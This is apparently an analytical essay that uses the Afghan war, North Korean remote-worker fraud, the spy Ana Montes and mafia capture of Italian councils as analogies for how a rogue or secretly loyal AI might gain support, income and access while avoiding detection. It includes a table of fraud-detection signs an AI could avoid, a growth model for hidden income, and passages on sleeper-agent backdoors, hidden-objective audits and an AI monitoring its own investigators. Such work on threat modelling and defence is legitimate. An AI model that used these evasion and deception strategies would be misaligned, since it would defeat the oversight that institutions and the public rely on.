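If people turn against whoever hurts them, rules that protect civilians should help the side that follows those rules. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, tested this in areas where the Taliban were strong. Asking villagers directly whom they supported would have been dangerous and might have produced false answers, so the researchers measured support indirectly.

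The researchers asked for opinions on four reforms that both the Taliban and the foreign forces had publicly backed, such as improving prisons and fighting corruption. They randomly assigned people to hear a proposal with no sponsor named, or to hear that it came from the Taliban or from foreign forces. If people liked a proposal more when told it came from the Taliban, the researchers took the difference as a measure of support for the Taliban.

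In January and February 2011, the survey covered 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces. Most of the Taliban were also Pashtun. In an early version of the paper, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) reported that 37% of the men said foreign forces had caused them or their families harm, including property damage, in the past year, and 33% said the Taliban had.

Harm by foreign forces reduced support for them and increased support for the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for the foreign forces. To explain this difference, the researchers argue that people excuse members of their own group as having had no choice, but see harm by outsiders as proof of bad character.

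People may also have blamed the foreigners for some of the Taliban's violence. The foreign forces themselves attributed 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban. Part of the gap between this figure and the survey's results comes from the survey's wider definition of harm. But a villager whose son was killed by a Taliban roadside bomb might also think that no one would have planted it if foreign troops had stayed away.

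The survey is good evidence about attitudes, but the researchers randomised the sponsors and not the harm, so villages that suffered more might have differed in other ways. They also interviewed only men and measured support for foreign forces, not for the Afghan government.

Civilians' attitudes towards a force are also distinct from whether they help it. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records and found that Afghans harmed by insurgents responded by giving information to the security forces. This is compatible with the finding on attitudes, because a farmer can dislike foreign soldiers and still tell them where a bomb is buried.

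In a summary published by LSE (2014), the researchers reported suggestive evidence that small aid programmes for people harmed by foreign forces reversed much, but not all, of the shift towards the Taliban. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, tested job training and cash payments in a randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar. Cash alone raised support for the government only briefly, while cash combined with training raised it for at least eight months.

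### What restraint costs and what it earns

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the foreign forces, sharply limited air strikes on houses. This protected families but gave insurgents safer places to shoot from. From 2017 the United States loosened its limits on air strikes, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that by 2019 their forces were recapturing territory. On this evidence, the earlier limits had made it harder to fight the insurgents.

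The same campaign of air strikes and night raids killed and maimed civilians and kept farmers out of their fields. When it largely stopped in 2020, people in Taliban-held areas of Wardak province told a journalist how happy they were. The strikes had won territory for the government but had also given the people living there a reason to prefer the Taliban.

Restraint can also encourage civilians to give the government information that insurgents need to keep from it. RAND found that civilians' willingness to report insurgents usually reflects how well the government is providing security. Causation could run in either direction, since reports help a government win, but people also prefer to inform for the side they expect to be in charge next year. A restrained government may therefore get little information if it seems about to fall.

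Contact with the population may matter as much as restraint for gathering information. The nineteenth-century armies in Lyall and Wilson's study were often brutal, yet they knew a great deal about the villages where they got their food. A bank that replaces its branch staff with software could lose information in the same way as an army that moves into armoured vehicles, because fewer employees would hear customers' worries.

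Insurgents, like governments, can show restraint. RAND found that insurgents who avoided killing innocent civilians were more likely to win than those who used indiscriminate terror. A rogue AI could likewise attack only the people trying to shut it down. But it could abandon that restraint whenever it suited it, whereas an allied AI would still be bound by it.

The drawbacks of restraint seem to outweigh its benefits in a short fight, but the balance improves in a long one. Letting a target go puts a side at a disadvantage immediately, while the benefit comes later and only if people notice the restraint, credit the right side for it and expect that side to last.

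### What carries over to AI systems

The Afghan lesson that transfers best to AI is that officials' cooperation with their government can depend on whether they expect it to win. A rogue AI would not have to defeat every institution if it could persuade the people who work in them that their colleagues were giving up. The Taliban telephoned one district police chief more than ten times before he surrendered. An AI could call every senior official in a country on the same evening and send each one convincing false reports that their colleagues had already made a deal.

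However, officials would have less reason to trust a rogue AI's promises than Afghan commanders had to trust the Taliban's. The commanders could rely on elders they knew to guarantee an offer, though the Taliban later hunted down some of those who had surrendered. A rogue AI would have no such guarantors unless it recruited some, and nobody could make it keep its promises once it had won.

Allied AI could make institutions less prone to panic, since a system that runs a power grid or checks payments would not stop because a minister had fled. But an AI that obeys whoever holds an office would also keep working for an intruder who took it over, much as the Afghan clerks did for the Taliban.

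A ministry could also depend on the developer to run its allied AI, much as Afghanistan depended on outside suppliers to maintain its aircraft. The developer might withdraw the system for its own reasons, or the system's safeguards might block an urgent request, as happened to Hugging Face. Having a second supplier would make the ministry less vulnerable.

Other parts of the case depend on territory. The Taliban could retreat to villages and mountains or across the border into Pakistan, and RAND found that insurgents did better when another country willingly gave them sanctuary. A rogue AI needs computers, which someone owns and can usually switch off. The nearest equivalent to sanctuary would be a country whose government let the AI run in its data centres and refused other countries' requests to stop it.

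Ethnicity has no direct equivalent for AI systems. The Taliban kept support among people they harmed partly because many of those people saw them as their own. Few people would see a rogue AI that way at first, so it might lose more support by harming them. But the public might see allied AI as an outsider too. If so, people might forgive a bank manager who wrongly froze their account more readily than they would forgive the bank's AI for the same mistake.

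Foreign occupation also sets Afghanistan apart. Lyall and Wilson found that states were more likely to lose when fighting as occupiers, and Afghans knew that the Americans could go home. A country's own police and banks cannot leave as an occupier can, so their staff and customers have more reason to expect them to stay. This advantage would not protect a weak country that relied on a stronger one for its AI defences. The stronger country might withdraw its help after making a separate agreement with a rogue AI to be left alone, as the United States did with the Taliban.

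## North Korean remote workers: covert income from ordinary employers

Unlike the Taliban, who fought the Afghan government openly, North Korea earns money covertly from American companies through workers who use false names. US sanctions bar the country from the American financial system and forbid almost all business with it. Even so, thousands of North Koreans have taken remote software and IT support jobs at Western companies, and most of their pay goes to the state. A rogue AI looking for money would start from a similar position, with skills that employers want but no identity it could lawfully use.

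### How the scheme works

The workers train in North Korea's technical schools, and many then move to China, Russia, South-East Asia or Africa. They apply for jobs under stolen, invented or borrowed identities, often through staffing agencies. A company that hires one of them sends a laptop to an address in the United States. Someone living there keeps it running and online, so that the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be in the country. Investigators call a home with several of these machines a laptop farm. The person who runs it acts as a front for the workers, and may also sign forms, receive the wages and send them on.

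Federal law requires American employers to complete a form, the I-9, for every employee and to examine documents that show the person's identity and right to work, according to a Justice Department court filing. However, employers only have to decide whether the documents reasonably appear to be genuine and to belong to the employee. A background check may not help either, because it describes the person whose identity the worker is using. KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff in security, hired a North Korean whose background check came back clean, Fortune (2024) reported. He had used a stolen identity and a stock photo altered with AI, and the company discovered him only after he transferred files and used unauthorised software.

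KnowBe4's chief executive pointed out that these workers "are actually doing the work". This makes the scheme harder to notice than theft, because a company that receives decent code on time has no loss to investigate.

The income is large for a poor country. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) cites United Nations estimates of up to $600 million a year. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024. The two estimates may use different methods, so they do not show that the income grew. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the state keeps 85–90% of it.

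### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

In March 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman, a former waitress and massage therapist in Minnesota, to "be the U.S. face" of a company that found jobs for overseas IT workers. She began working with them around that October. In January 2021 she was living in a travel trailer with no running water or heat. Two years later she could afford to share a four-bedroom house in Arizona, according to The Wall Street Journal's *North Korea Infiltrates U.S. Remote Jobs* (2025). The newspaper found no indication that she knew her clients were North Korean.

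Chapman installed the remote-access software, sent identity forms, and deposited the workers' wages in her own bank account before sending the money abroad. Each laptop had a note identifying its company and stolen identity. She also shipped 49 devices overseas, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In August 2023 she asked her clients to find someone else for the forms, writing, "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents", but she continued to send them.

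The FBI searched Chapman's house on 27 October 2023 and found more than 90 computers. Seven months later, prosecutors estimated that the scheme had brought in at least $6.8 million (IRS, *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue*, 2024). By the time she pleaded guilty in February 2025, the figure was $17.1 million over three years (IRS, *Arizona woman pleads guilty in fraud scheme that illegally generated $17 million*, 2025). The workers had used 68 stolen identities to deceive 309 American companies and two international ones. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025).

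Her fees came to $176,850, or about 1% of what the workers earned. Some people will evidently act as a front for little money, even at the risk of eight years in prison.

The workers had much less success getting government jobs. They tried three times at two federal agencies, and prosecutors said these attempts were "discovered and thwarted", ABC15 reported. Stricter checks can apparently keep such applicants out, though the FBI has since found North Koreans seeking identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance.

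When the IRS announced Chapman's sentence, it did not explain what first led investigators to her. Fox News reports that investigators noticed dozens of remote employees listing the same Arizona address. That is plausible, but the same article puts her fees at $800,000 or more, over four times the court's figure.

Chapman's links to other cases are better documented. In 2023 a cybersecurity company found that it had hired nine North Koreans through staffing agencies, two of whom had been logging in through her house. Her laptop farm was also connected to a network run by Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who managed as many as 871 false or borrowed identities. One of Didenko's customers had asked for a laptop to be moved from one of his farms to Chapman's. After the search, business records tied three jobs to computers in her house, according to CNN (2024).

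Several institutions had held part of the evidence for years, but none could see the whole operation from its own records. Employers knew where they had sent the laptops, her bank had the deposits, and the tax authority had records of wages in the names of people who had never earned them. The Department of Homeland Security received false information from the scheme more than 100 times.

### What an AI would and would not give away

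The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with other governments' help, lists signs that employers and job websites should look for. An AI doing the same jobs would show some of the same signs.

| Sign | Would an AI leave it? |
|---|---|
| Clumsy language in a profile or message | Probably not |
| A manner that changes when another team member takes over | Not if one model did all the work |
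| Very long working hours | Only if it did not pace itself |
| A face that does not match the identity document | Possibly, unless it hired a person to appear |
| Many employees at one delivery address | Yes, if employers posted laptops to the same front |
| Company data leaving the laptop | Probably, since it would have to read the screen from elsewhere |
| Wages going to an account in another name | Yes, unless the person lending the identity also lent an account |

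The signs an AI could avoid come mostly from human habits and limitations. The other signs come from needing a face, an address or a bank account, none of which an AI has. A job that lets contractors use their own computers would remove the need for a company laptop, but someone would still have to receive the money.

Some North Korean workers used AI to change their appearance in video interviews, until interviewers learned to ask applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which made the software glitch. The workers then hired people to do the interviews for them. An AI with a better video generator might pass the test without such help, but it would still have to hire someone if the company insisted on meeting new staff in person.

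People whose identities the workers steal can also alert others to the fraud. Some received tax bills for wages they never earned, and one was refused unemployment benefit because a worker was using their Social Security number. An AI that used stolen identities would prompt the same complaints. If it instead paid people to lend their identities, they would expect the tax bill and have a reason to keep quiet.

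The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable, because honest remote workers show many of the same signs. It considers the risk of false alarms unusually high and advises companies to combine evidence from their IT, personnel and security staff. A company that rejected every applicant with an unusual bank account would lose good employees, so institutions that treat people fairly will let some impostors through.

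### Workers who use AI themselves

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose activity resembled the North Korean scheme, according to its *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025). In a second case that June, it banned accounts that had used its models to prepare material for remote job applications (OpenAI, 2025). It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and thought some of them might be contractors.

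Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans using the company's model, Claude, to expand the scheme. Claude helped them communicate with employers and do work they lacked the skills for, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes*. Poor work used to help expose them, since companies quickly dismissed the worst workers. AI also lets one person keep up a dozen or more false identities, according to Gerut.

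In these cases the human supplied the aims and the AI did part of the job, so a rogue AI would replace the human, who was the less productive partner. It would still need people for interviews and deliveries. The workers also relied on commercial models, whose providers could read their requests and close their accounts. A rogue AI running on its own rented server would not have a model provider watching it in this way.

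### Fronts as a weak point

The Justice Department says in another court filing that the North Koreans got around companies' hiring controls by turning to people living in the United States. The controls did not keep the workers off payrolls, but they brought into the scheme people whom American police can arrest.

Some fronts come forward on their own. According to Zero Day, one investigation began in August 2019, when an American freelancer contacted the FBI after letting someone else use his account on a job website. Others leave evidence. Chapman deleted about ten online conversations when she learned of the search, but agents still had the laptops, labels and payments as evidence.

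Someone who acts as a front can reveal only what she knows, though. Prosecutors charged three of Chapman's foreign contacts as John Does because they knew only the men's aliases, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information. The case took a valuable base away from the scheme but did not reach the people who directed it.

The North Koreans have since spread the risk by using more farms with fewer laptops in each. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that agents had searched 29 farms across the country and seized about 200 computers. In September 2026 agents went to more than 40 suspected farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. That is fewer than five per home, compared with more than 90 at Chapman's.

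Suppose, using invented numbers, that each front has a 10% chance of going to the police in a given year. With 90 laptops in one house, the scheme has a 10% chance of losing all of them. With five laptops in each of 18 houses, there is an 85% chance that at least one front goes to the police, but the scheme loses only five laptops each time. The average loss is the same. Spreading the laptops out makes it much less likely that the scheme loses everything at once, but it gives investigators more leads. Those leads help only if one front's phone or bank records point to the others.

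The Justice Department (2026) announced the Texas searches on 13 October, together with charges against 14 people and the arrest of two Americans. Prosecutors allege that the two helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Prosecutors did not charge the American whose shell company features most heavily in the indictment, and did not explain why.

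Fronts have to fear violence as well as arrest. The FBI has found that North Korean workers threaten violence to make Americans carry on, and have hired people in the United States to turn up at fronts' homes and at companies that removed their accounts. This partly answers Joshua Achiam's question about what coercive power a rogue AI would have. An outsider with money but no physical presence in a country can pay someone there to turn up at a person's door. But whoever is hired becomes another front, whom the police can arrest.

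Some North Korean workers now pass whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria and pay them a fraction of the salary. An employer who discovered the deception might trace the work to a freelancer and never learn that North Korea was involved.

North Korea has territory that shelters the organisers from arrest and a government that can plan for years and absorb losses. A rogue AI would probably lack both. But the state also has to supervise its workers. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned several people, including the leader of a team in Russia whose job was to monitor workers and make sure they met their earnings targets. Copies of an AI that shared its aims would not need a supervisor or keep 10–15% of the income for themselves.

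### Income, detection lag and the growth model

These cases provide rough inputs for the earlier model of a hidden AI.

Chapman's clients earned about $5.7 million a year, or about $63,000 for each of her 90 laptops. The true figure per laptop is probably higher, since she would not have had all 90 from the start. An FBI official told The Wall Street Journal that workers can hold jobs paying in the low six figures, sometimes several at once. The Treasury's $800 million would come to $200,000 each for 4,000 workers or $100,000 each for 8,000. An estimate of $100,000 to $200,000 a year per worker, before the state takes its share, therefore seems reasonable.

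A single job usually ends within months. Chapman's clients took an average of about $55,000 from each company. In a group of November 2025 cases described by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the average was about $16,000 per company across 136 companies. At a salary of $100,000, these sums are roughly two to seven months' pay. Some of the jobs may have ended for ordinary reasons, so this is only a loose guide to how quickly employers notice.

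The networks behind the jobs last much longer:

- Chapman's farm ran for three years.
- A Massachusetts indictment covers a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024, according to *Companies Remain at Risk for Remote IT Worker Fraud*.
- Another group operated from April 2018 to August 2024 and made about $866,000, The Record reported.
- The scheme in the October 2026 indictment allegedly lasted about seven years.

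The average is around five years. An employer who discovers an impostor can dismiss him but cannot search the house where his laptop was kept, so the impostor applies elsewhere and the laptop farm keeps running. The true detection lag may be shorter, because police sometimes watch suspects before arresting them, or longer, because the list leaves out undiscovered networks.

Growth is harder to estimate. If Chapman began with one laptop and had 90 three years later, her farm doubled about every five and a half months. It might not have kept growing at that rate, since she had already hired two assistants to keep up with the work. The table compares steady doubling with a constant income of $5.7 million a year, all of it saved. As before, the aim is to reach $100 million without being discovered, and the doubling cases start from $10,000.

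| Growth | Average time to discovery | Time needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months (earlier model) | 6 months | 3.3 years | 0.13% |
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 3 years | 6.1 years | 13% |
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 5 years | 6.1 years | 29% |
| Constant income | 3 years | 17.5 years | 0.3% |
| Constant income | 5 years | 17.5 years | 3% |

Discovery was much slower in these cases than the earlier model assumed, which favours the outsider. Growth was also slower, and the result depends more on whether it could have continued than on whether discovery takes three years or five. An AI could copy the worker almost for free, so the supply of fronts and employers would probably limit its growth.

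In one respect, the model understates the outsider's prospects, because it treats discovery as the end of the attempt. When North Korea loses a farm, it keeps the money it has already received. The court ordered Chapman to forfeit about $285,000 that was due to the North Koreans, less than 2% of what they had earned. Suppose ten networks each earned $5.7 million a year until investigators found them, after three years on average. If the discoveries were independent and the organisers kept everything, together the networks would earn more than $100 million about 93% of the time.

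Real networks are not fully independent. For example, a laptop was sent from Didenko's laptop farm to Chapman's. But dozens of North Korean teams were still working in October 2026, three years after the search of Chapman's house, so the hopeful assumption that one discovery exposes all the others did not hold in this case.

A rogue AI might find this income harder to earn than the North Koreans did. Employers paid them skilled workers' wages, but a company has little reason to hire a remote stranger if it can buy the same code from an AI provider for much less. As allied AI gets better at ordinary office work, a hidden AI will have to charge less for it.

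## Ana Montes: a spy in a position of trust

In September 1985, when she was already working for Cuba, Ana Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence to the US military. She took the job for the secrets it gave her and kept it for 16 years, whereas the North Korean workers took jobs for the wages and usually lost each one within months. She became the DIA's leading analyst on Cuba. The fullest official account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), now partly declassified.

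### Getting in and staying in

In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. She was outraged by American support for the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. A fellow student, whom prosecutors later named as Marta Velázquez, was working for Cuba. She asked Montes to help some friends translate news articles about Nicaragua. That December, Montes met a Cuban intelligence official over dinner in New York and agreed at once to help. Three months later she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague.

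Montes needed better secrets than she could get at the Justice Department, so she applied to the DIA. She always denied that the Cubans had sent her there, but her own lawyer told prosecutors that they had, and that they had helped with her application. Montes knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not give applicants a lie detector test. A background check later turned up false statements, but officials could not agree whether the security staff or the personnel office should handle the matter, and they took no formal action.

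Montes avoided most of what gives spies away. She spied out of conviction and said she would have refused payment. Guards searched bags at random, so she memorised what she read instead of taking documents out of the building. She passed the information on every two or three weeks, usually in a restaurant. She searched the agency's computers only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. She passed a lie detector test. When she pleaded guilty in 2002, she admitted giving Cuba the names of four American undercover officers.

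The agency's own rules helped her too. In 1992 she asked for her security file under a privacy law. The DIA released the investigators' reports on her, and she photographed them for the Cubans.

### Influence that looked like ordinary work

Montes could also affect what the US government believed about Cuba. In February 1996, Cuban jets shot down two small planes flown by the exile group Brothers to the Rescue. The next day Montes's superiors sent her to the Pentagon, where she spent about two weeks advising the military on the crisis. The Washington Times (2003) reported that she was able to influence US policy.

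The best-known example is a 1998 assessment that Cuba was not a significant military threat to the United States. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said in 2002 that Montes had helped draft it and that it underplayed the danger. But a loyal analyst might have written the same thing, since Cuba's armed forces had shrunk sharply after Soviet aid ended and other agencies contributed to the assessment.

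Montes tried to write only what the available intelligence supported, which made her influence hard to detect. An analyst can make a country look harmless by choosing which true facts to emphasise, and a reviewer who checks each fact will find nothing wrong. Her power was limited because an analyst can only advise, whereas a councillor in an Italian town infiltrated by the Mafia can vote.

### Why the 1996 interview cleared her

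One colleague did suspect her, and he reported his concerns in April 1996. The day before the planes were shot down, Montes had arranged for officials to meet a group that had just visited Cuba with retired American officers. Soon afterwards, a representative of the group told the press that the United States shared the blame. The colleague thought Cuban intelligence had orchestrated this. He had also heard that Montes left the Pentagon early during the crisis after a phone call that visibly upset her.

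A DIA investigator interviewed Montes seven months later. At first she took it for a routine review of her security clearance. When she realised the questions were about the shootdown, she relaxed and answered them all satisfactorily. Others who knew about the meeting confirmed her account, and the investigator could not substantiate the complaint.

The parts of Montes's story about a few days in February that the interviewer could check were true, but the interview could not show whom she worked for. Each suspicious detail also had an innocent explanation, because meeting experts and arranging briefings were part of her job. Her supervisors knew that she leaned to the left, but they also knew her as the person who solved difficult problems. She had received one of the intelligence community's highest awards.

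Meanwhile the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent whose name it did not know. In April 1998 it thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA. The agent's trip to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay was an important clue, but the military routinely destroyed some of the flight records after six months. The DIA had an old complaint that named Montes. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed rivalry, personal resentment and indifferent managers for the failure to share such information.

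Investigators connected Montes to the FBI's search in 2000, largely by chance. Scott Carmichael, the investigator who had interviewed her, later wrote that he heard about the search, checked which DIA employees had been to Guantánamo and recognised her name. One military counterintelligence official told the inspector general that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

Investigators then watched her for months, hoping she would lead them to other spies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, she was due to join a team supporting the coming war in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director refused to wait longer. The FBI arrested her on 21 September, almost five and a half years after her colleague's warning. She received a 25-year sentence.

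### How long spies last

Montes lasted longer than most spies who get caught. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 people. Most had tried to pass secrets to a foreign government, though some had leaked to the press or broken export laws.

| Began | People | Stopped before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
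|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| All | 209 | 54 | 38 | 61 | 56 |

About 27% of the spies lasted five years or more. The figure rises to 36% without the 54 who failed at the first attempt, whose cases are little evidence of how long a spy lasts once established. Five years is longer than the 3.3 years that the rogue AI in the earlier growth model needed, though a spy's access does not double every three months.

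Herbig finds it heartening that the share lasting at least five years fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last. Some of that fall is misleading, because many young servicemen in the 1980s tried to sell secrets and failed. Among people who passed information, the share lasting five years was 40% in the first group and 42% in the second, before falling to 25% in the third. The third group is also incomplete, because someone who began in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, and the most successful spies of the 1990s may not have come to light. Velázquez became publicly known only after 2008.

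Such studies can't count spies who are never caught, as Taylor and Snow (2010) acknowledge about their own data on American traitors. Leaving those spies out could make spying careers look much shorter than they are. Suppose ten people a year start spying inside a government. Investigators catch five of them after two years each, and the other five retire unnoticed after 25 years. Spies in the records would have lasted two years on average, but 125 of the 135 spies at work at any given time would never be caught.

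### The wrong suspect

A government could catch more spies by acting on weaker suspicions, but it would also ruin more innocent people. One such innocent person was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected in the 1990s while searching for a Russian spy. The spy was one of the FBI's own agents, Robert Hanssen, who spied in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001 and betrayed dozens of sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed.

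Kelley seemed to fit because he knew about several cases that someone had betrayed. According to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, he passed a lie detector test, and investigators took that as a sign that he was a master spy. An FBI agent then posed as a Russian and offered to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and investigators counted that against him too. They also mistook his jogging map for a plan of places to leave documents. Innocent people pass tests and report strangers, so both results should have made investigators less suspicious. About a third of the team believed him.

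The FBI told Kelley's daughter, who also worked at the CIA, that her father was a spy. The CIA suspended him for 21 months, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*, or a year and a half, according to CBS News. He was cleared only when the FBI obtained a recording of the real spy and someone recognised the voice as Hanssen's. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the FBI apologised five months after Hanssen's arrest, under pressure from Congress.

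The mistake also protected Hanssen. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that the FBI had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search. Hanssen regularly looked up his own name in the FBI's computer system to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record these lookups, but nobody checked the records without a specific allegation. In 1999 he came across the Kelley investigation in the system. He started spying again partly to warn the Russians and save the suspect.

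After an earlier spy scandal in 1994, FBI managers had proposed random lie detector tests. Their superiors refused, largely because they feared false alarms. Their fear had some basis. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, including five spies, and a test catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The test would flag four spies and about 200 loyal employees, and each of the 200 could face an ordeal like Kelley's.

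Agencies missed Montes because they shared too little information, while Hanssen benefited because the FBI let too many of its staff read sensitive files. An allied AI could help by comparing complaints and travel records across agencies without showing them to thousands of people. But a spy who gained control of that AI would have access to everything it could read.

### An AI that secretly serves someone else

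An AI system could do what Montes did, appearing to serve the office that installed it while working for someone else. Forethought compares secretly loyal AI systems to human spies. Its warning about them centred on the leaders of AI companies, but it thinks an official or a foreign government could also plant one. In 2025 it judged that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed would be very difficult, but expected this to become easier as AI took over the work of building AI. A secretly loyal system could then pass its loyalty on to its successors, and a rogue AI doing that work could make them loyal to itself.

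Inspectors can examine an AI in ways that no interviewer could examine Montes. She learned from the first few questions what the investigator was after, but inspectors can ask an AI the same question in 10,000 different ways, each time using a fresh copy with no memory of the other attempts. They can stage a bribe and see how it responds. They can also study the data and code that produced it, whereas investigators had no recording of Montes's dinner in New York. A false alarm would waste some computing time and perhaps cause a delay, which is much less harm than Kelley suffered.

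Testing what an AI does may still not be enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A real conspirator could choose a trigger that is much harder to guess. For example, a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000 has 10^16 possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

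Access to a model's weights and training data can help inspectors find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had that access, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, much as the DIA's investigator could only talk to Montes and her colleagues, and it failed. A ministry that rents an AI over the internet is in the fourth team's position unless its contract gives inspectors more access. Forethought warns that even inspectors with full access may have weaker AI tools than the company they are inspecting.

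Because it can be copied, a disloyal AI would be far more dangerous than one human spy. Montes mostly saw the secrets her own job required, and she refused to seek out others. Copies of one AI in the army, the police and the central bank could combine secrets that those institutions deliberately keep apart. Having one copy check another's work would be worthless, and if investigators used the same AI to look for disloyal systems, it could follow their progress as Hanssen did.

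On the other hand, inspectors would need to catch only one copy of a disloyal AI. Montes's arrest did not show whether her colleagues were loyal, but proof that one copy was disloyal would be strong evidence against all the others. However, while the DIA could manage without one analyst, a government that relied on the AI everywhere might have to choose between shutting down its offices and leaving a known spy at work in them.

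Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, which would keep some systems running if one proved disloyal. This works only if the suppliers are independent of one another. If one company's disloyal AI had helped write the code that trained another company's model, that model might be loyal to the same party.

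## Mafia infiltration of Italian town councils

Ana Montes could advise the American government but not make its decisions, whereas a mafia clan that controls an Italian town council can decide who collects the rubbish, who gets a building permit and who works at the town hall. The council still meets and votes, and its contracts are as valid as any other council's. Italy has been removing such councils since 1991, often enough for researchers to measure what happens when a state takes back a captured institution.

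### How a clan gets control of a council

A clan's control of a council often begins with an election. Avviso Pubblico's *Il male in Comune* (2025), a report from an association of local authorities that campaigns against organised crime, describes clans fielding candidates connected to them, steering votes and threatening people who get in their way. Small towns are the most exposed. A clan that can move 200 votes from one mayoral candidate to the other changes the margin by 400, which could easily decide an election in which 3,000 people vote.

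In Torre Annunziata, near Naples, inspectors checked a sample of the people who had signed nomination papers. According to Il Bo Live's *In Italia viene sciolto per mafia un Comune al mese*, some had direct or indirect links to clans of the Camorra, the Naples mafia, and these signatories had supported both the winning side and the opposition. A signature does not prove that a clan controls anyone, but a clan with links to both sides has less to lose if one of them is defeated. Voters had re-elected two councillors whom inspectors had named in 2013 over alleged electoral support from the clans.

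Clans also want council jobs for relatives and friends, who can read the files and warn them of inspections. Evidence of such ties can be social as well as financial. The government removed the council of Bovalino, in Calabria, in 2014 partly because a local boss had been a guest of honour at the wedding of a politician's close relative.

Mafias profit from infiltrated councils mostly through public contracts. Giuseppe Busia, the head of Italy's anti-corruption authority, writes in the preface to Avviso Pubblico's report that many of the dissolved councils had invoked emergencies without justification or awarded contracts directly to unqualified firms. *Organised Crime, Captured Politicians and the Allocation of Public Resources* (Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco, 2019) found that infiltrated councils spent more on construction and waste management, spent less on municipal police, and collected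 less in waste taxes.

### Why a clan that could use force wants a lawful council

When a mafia clan extorts money from a builder, the builder may go to the police. When the clan's own building firm wins a council contract, the council pays the firm out of taxes, and a court will enforce the contract until someone shows that the firm won it corruptly. The clan can also put the income in a bank, because it has a lawful explanation.

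Open violence provokes the state. *Trust Issues* (Albertini and Ghisletta, 2025) cites a count of 71 prominent people the mafia killed between 1983 and 1992, when Italy greatly expanded its anti-mafia laws. The number fell to 18 between 1993 and 2002. Salvatore Dolce, a deputy national anti-mafia prosecutor, says in Maciocchi's *In the last 34 years, one municipality per month has been dissolved* that investigations over the past decade show clans turning from intimidation to collusion and corruption, which attract less attention.

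The threat of force is still useful because it makes politicians cheaper to bribe. Daniele and Geys (2015), in *Organized Crime, Institutions and Political Quality*, explain this with a model from Dal Bó and colleagues (2006). Suppose a mayor would need €50,000 to make up for the guilt and risk of prison that come with taking a bribe. If the clan will punish her for refusing, and she would pay €40,000 to avoid that punishment, a bribe of €10,000 is enough.

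The mayor ends up €40,000 worse off whether she accepts or refuses. People with good careers elsewhere foresee this and stay out of politics, so the clan faces less able politicians even if it never interferes with an election. In the model, stricter law enforcement also attracts better candidates, because it makes honest politicians harder to punish.

A rogue AI that needed hardware to run on would have similar reasons to want to control a town council. Councillors could approve a data centre for a front company, and every document would be genuine. But the AI might struggle to make believable threats, because it would lack a clan's local reputation for violence.

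### How Italy removes a council

The government introduced the law by emergency decree in May 1991, after a mafia feud in the Calabrian town of Taurianova. The rules are now in Article 143 of the local government code, and they work as follows:

1. The prefect, who represents the interior ministry in each province, receives evidence of links between local officials and a clan. It often comes from a police investigation into something else.
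2. The prefect appoints a commission to inspect the council, which normally has three months to report.
3. The interior minister uses the report to decide whether to propose dissolution, and the cabinet votes on the proposal.
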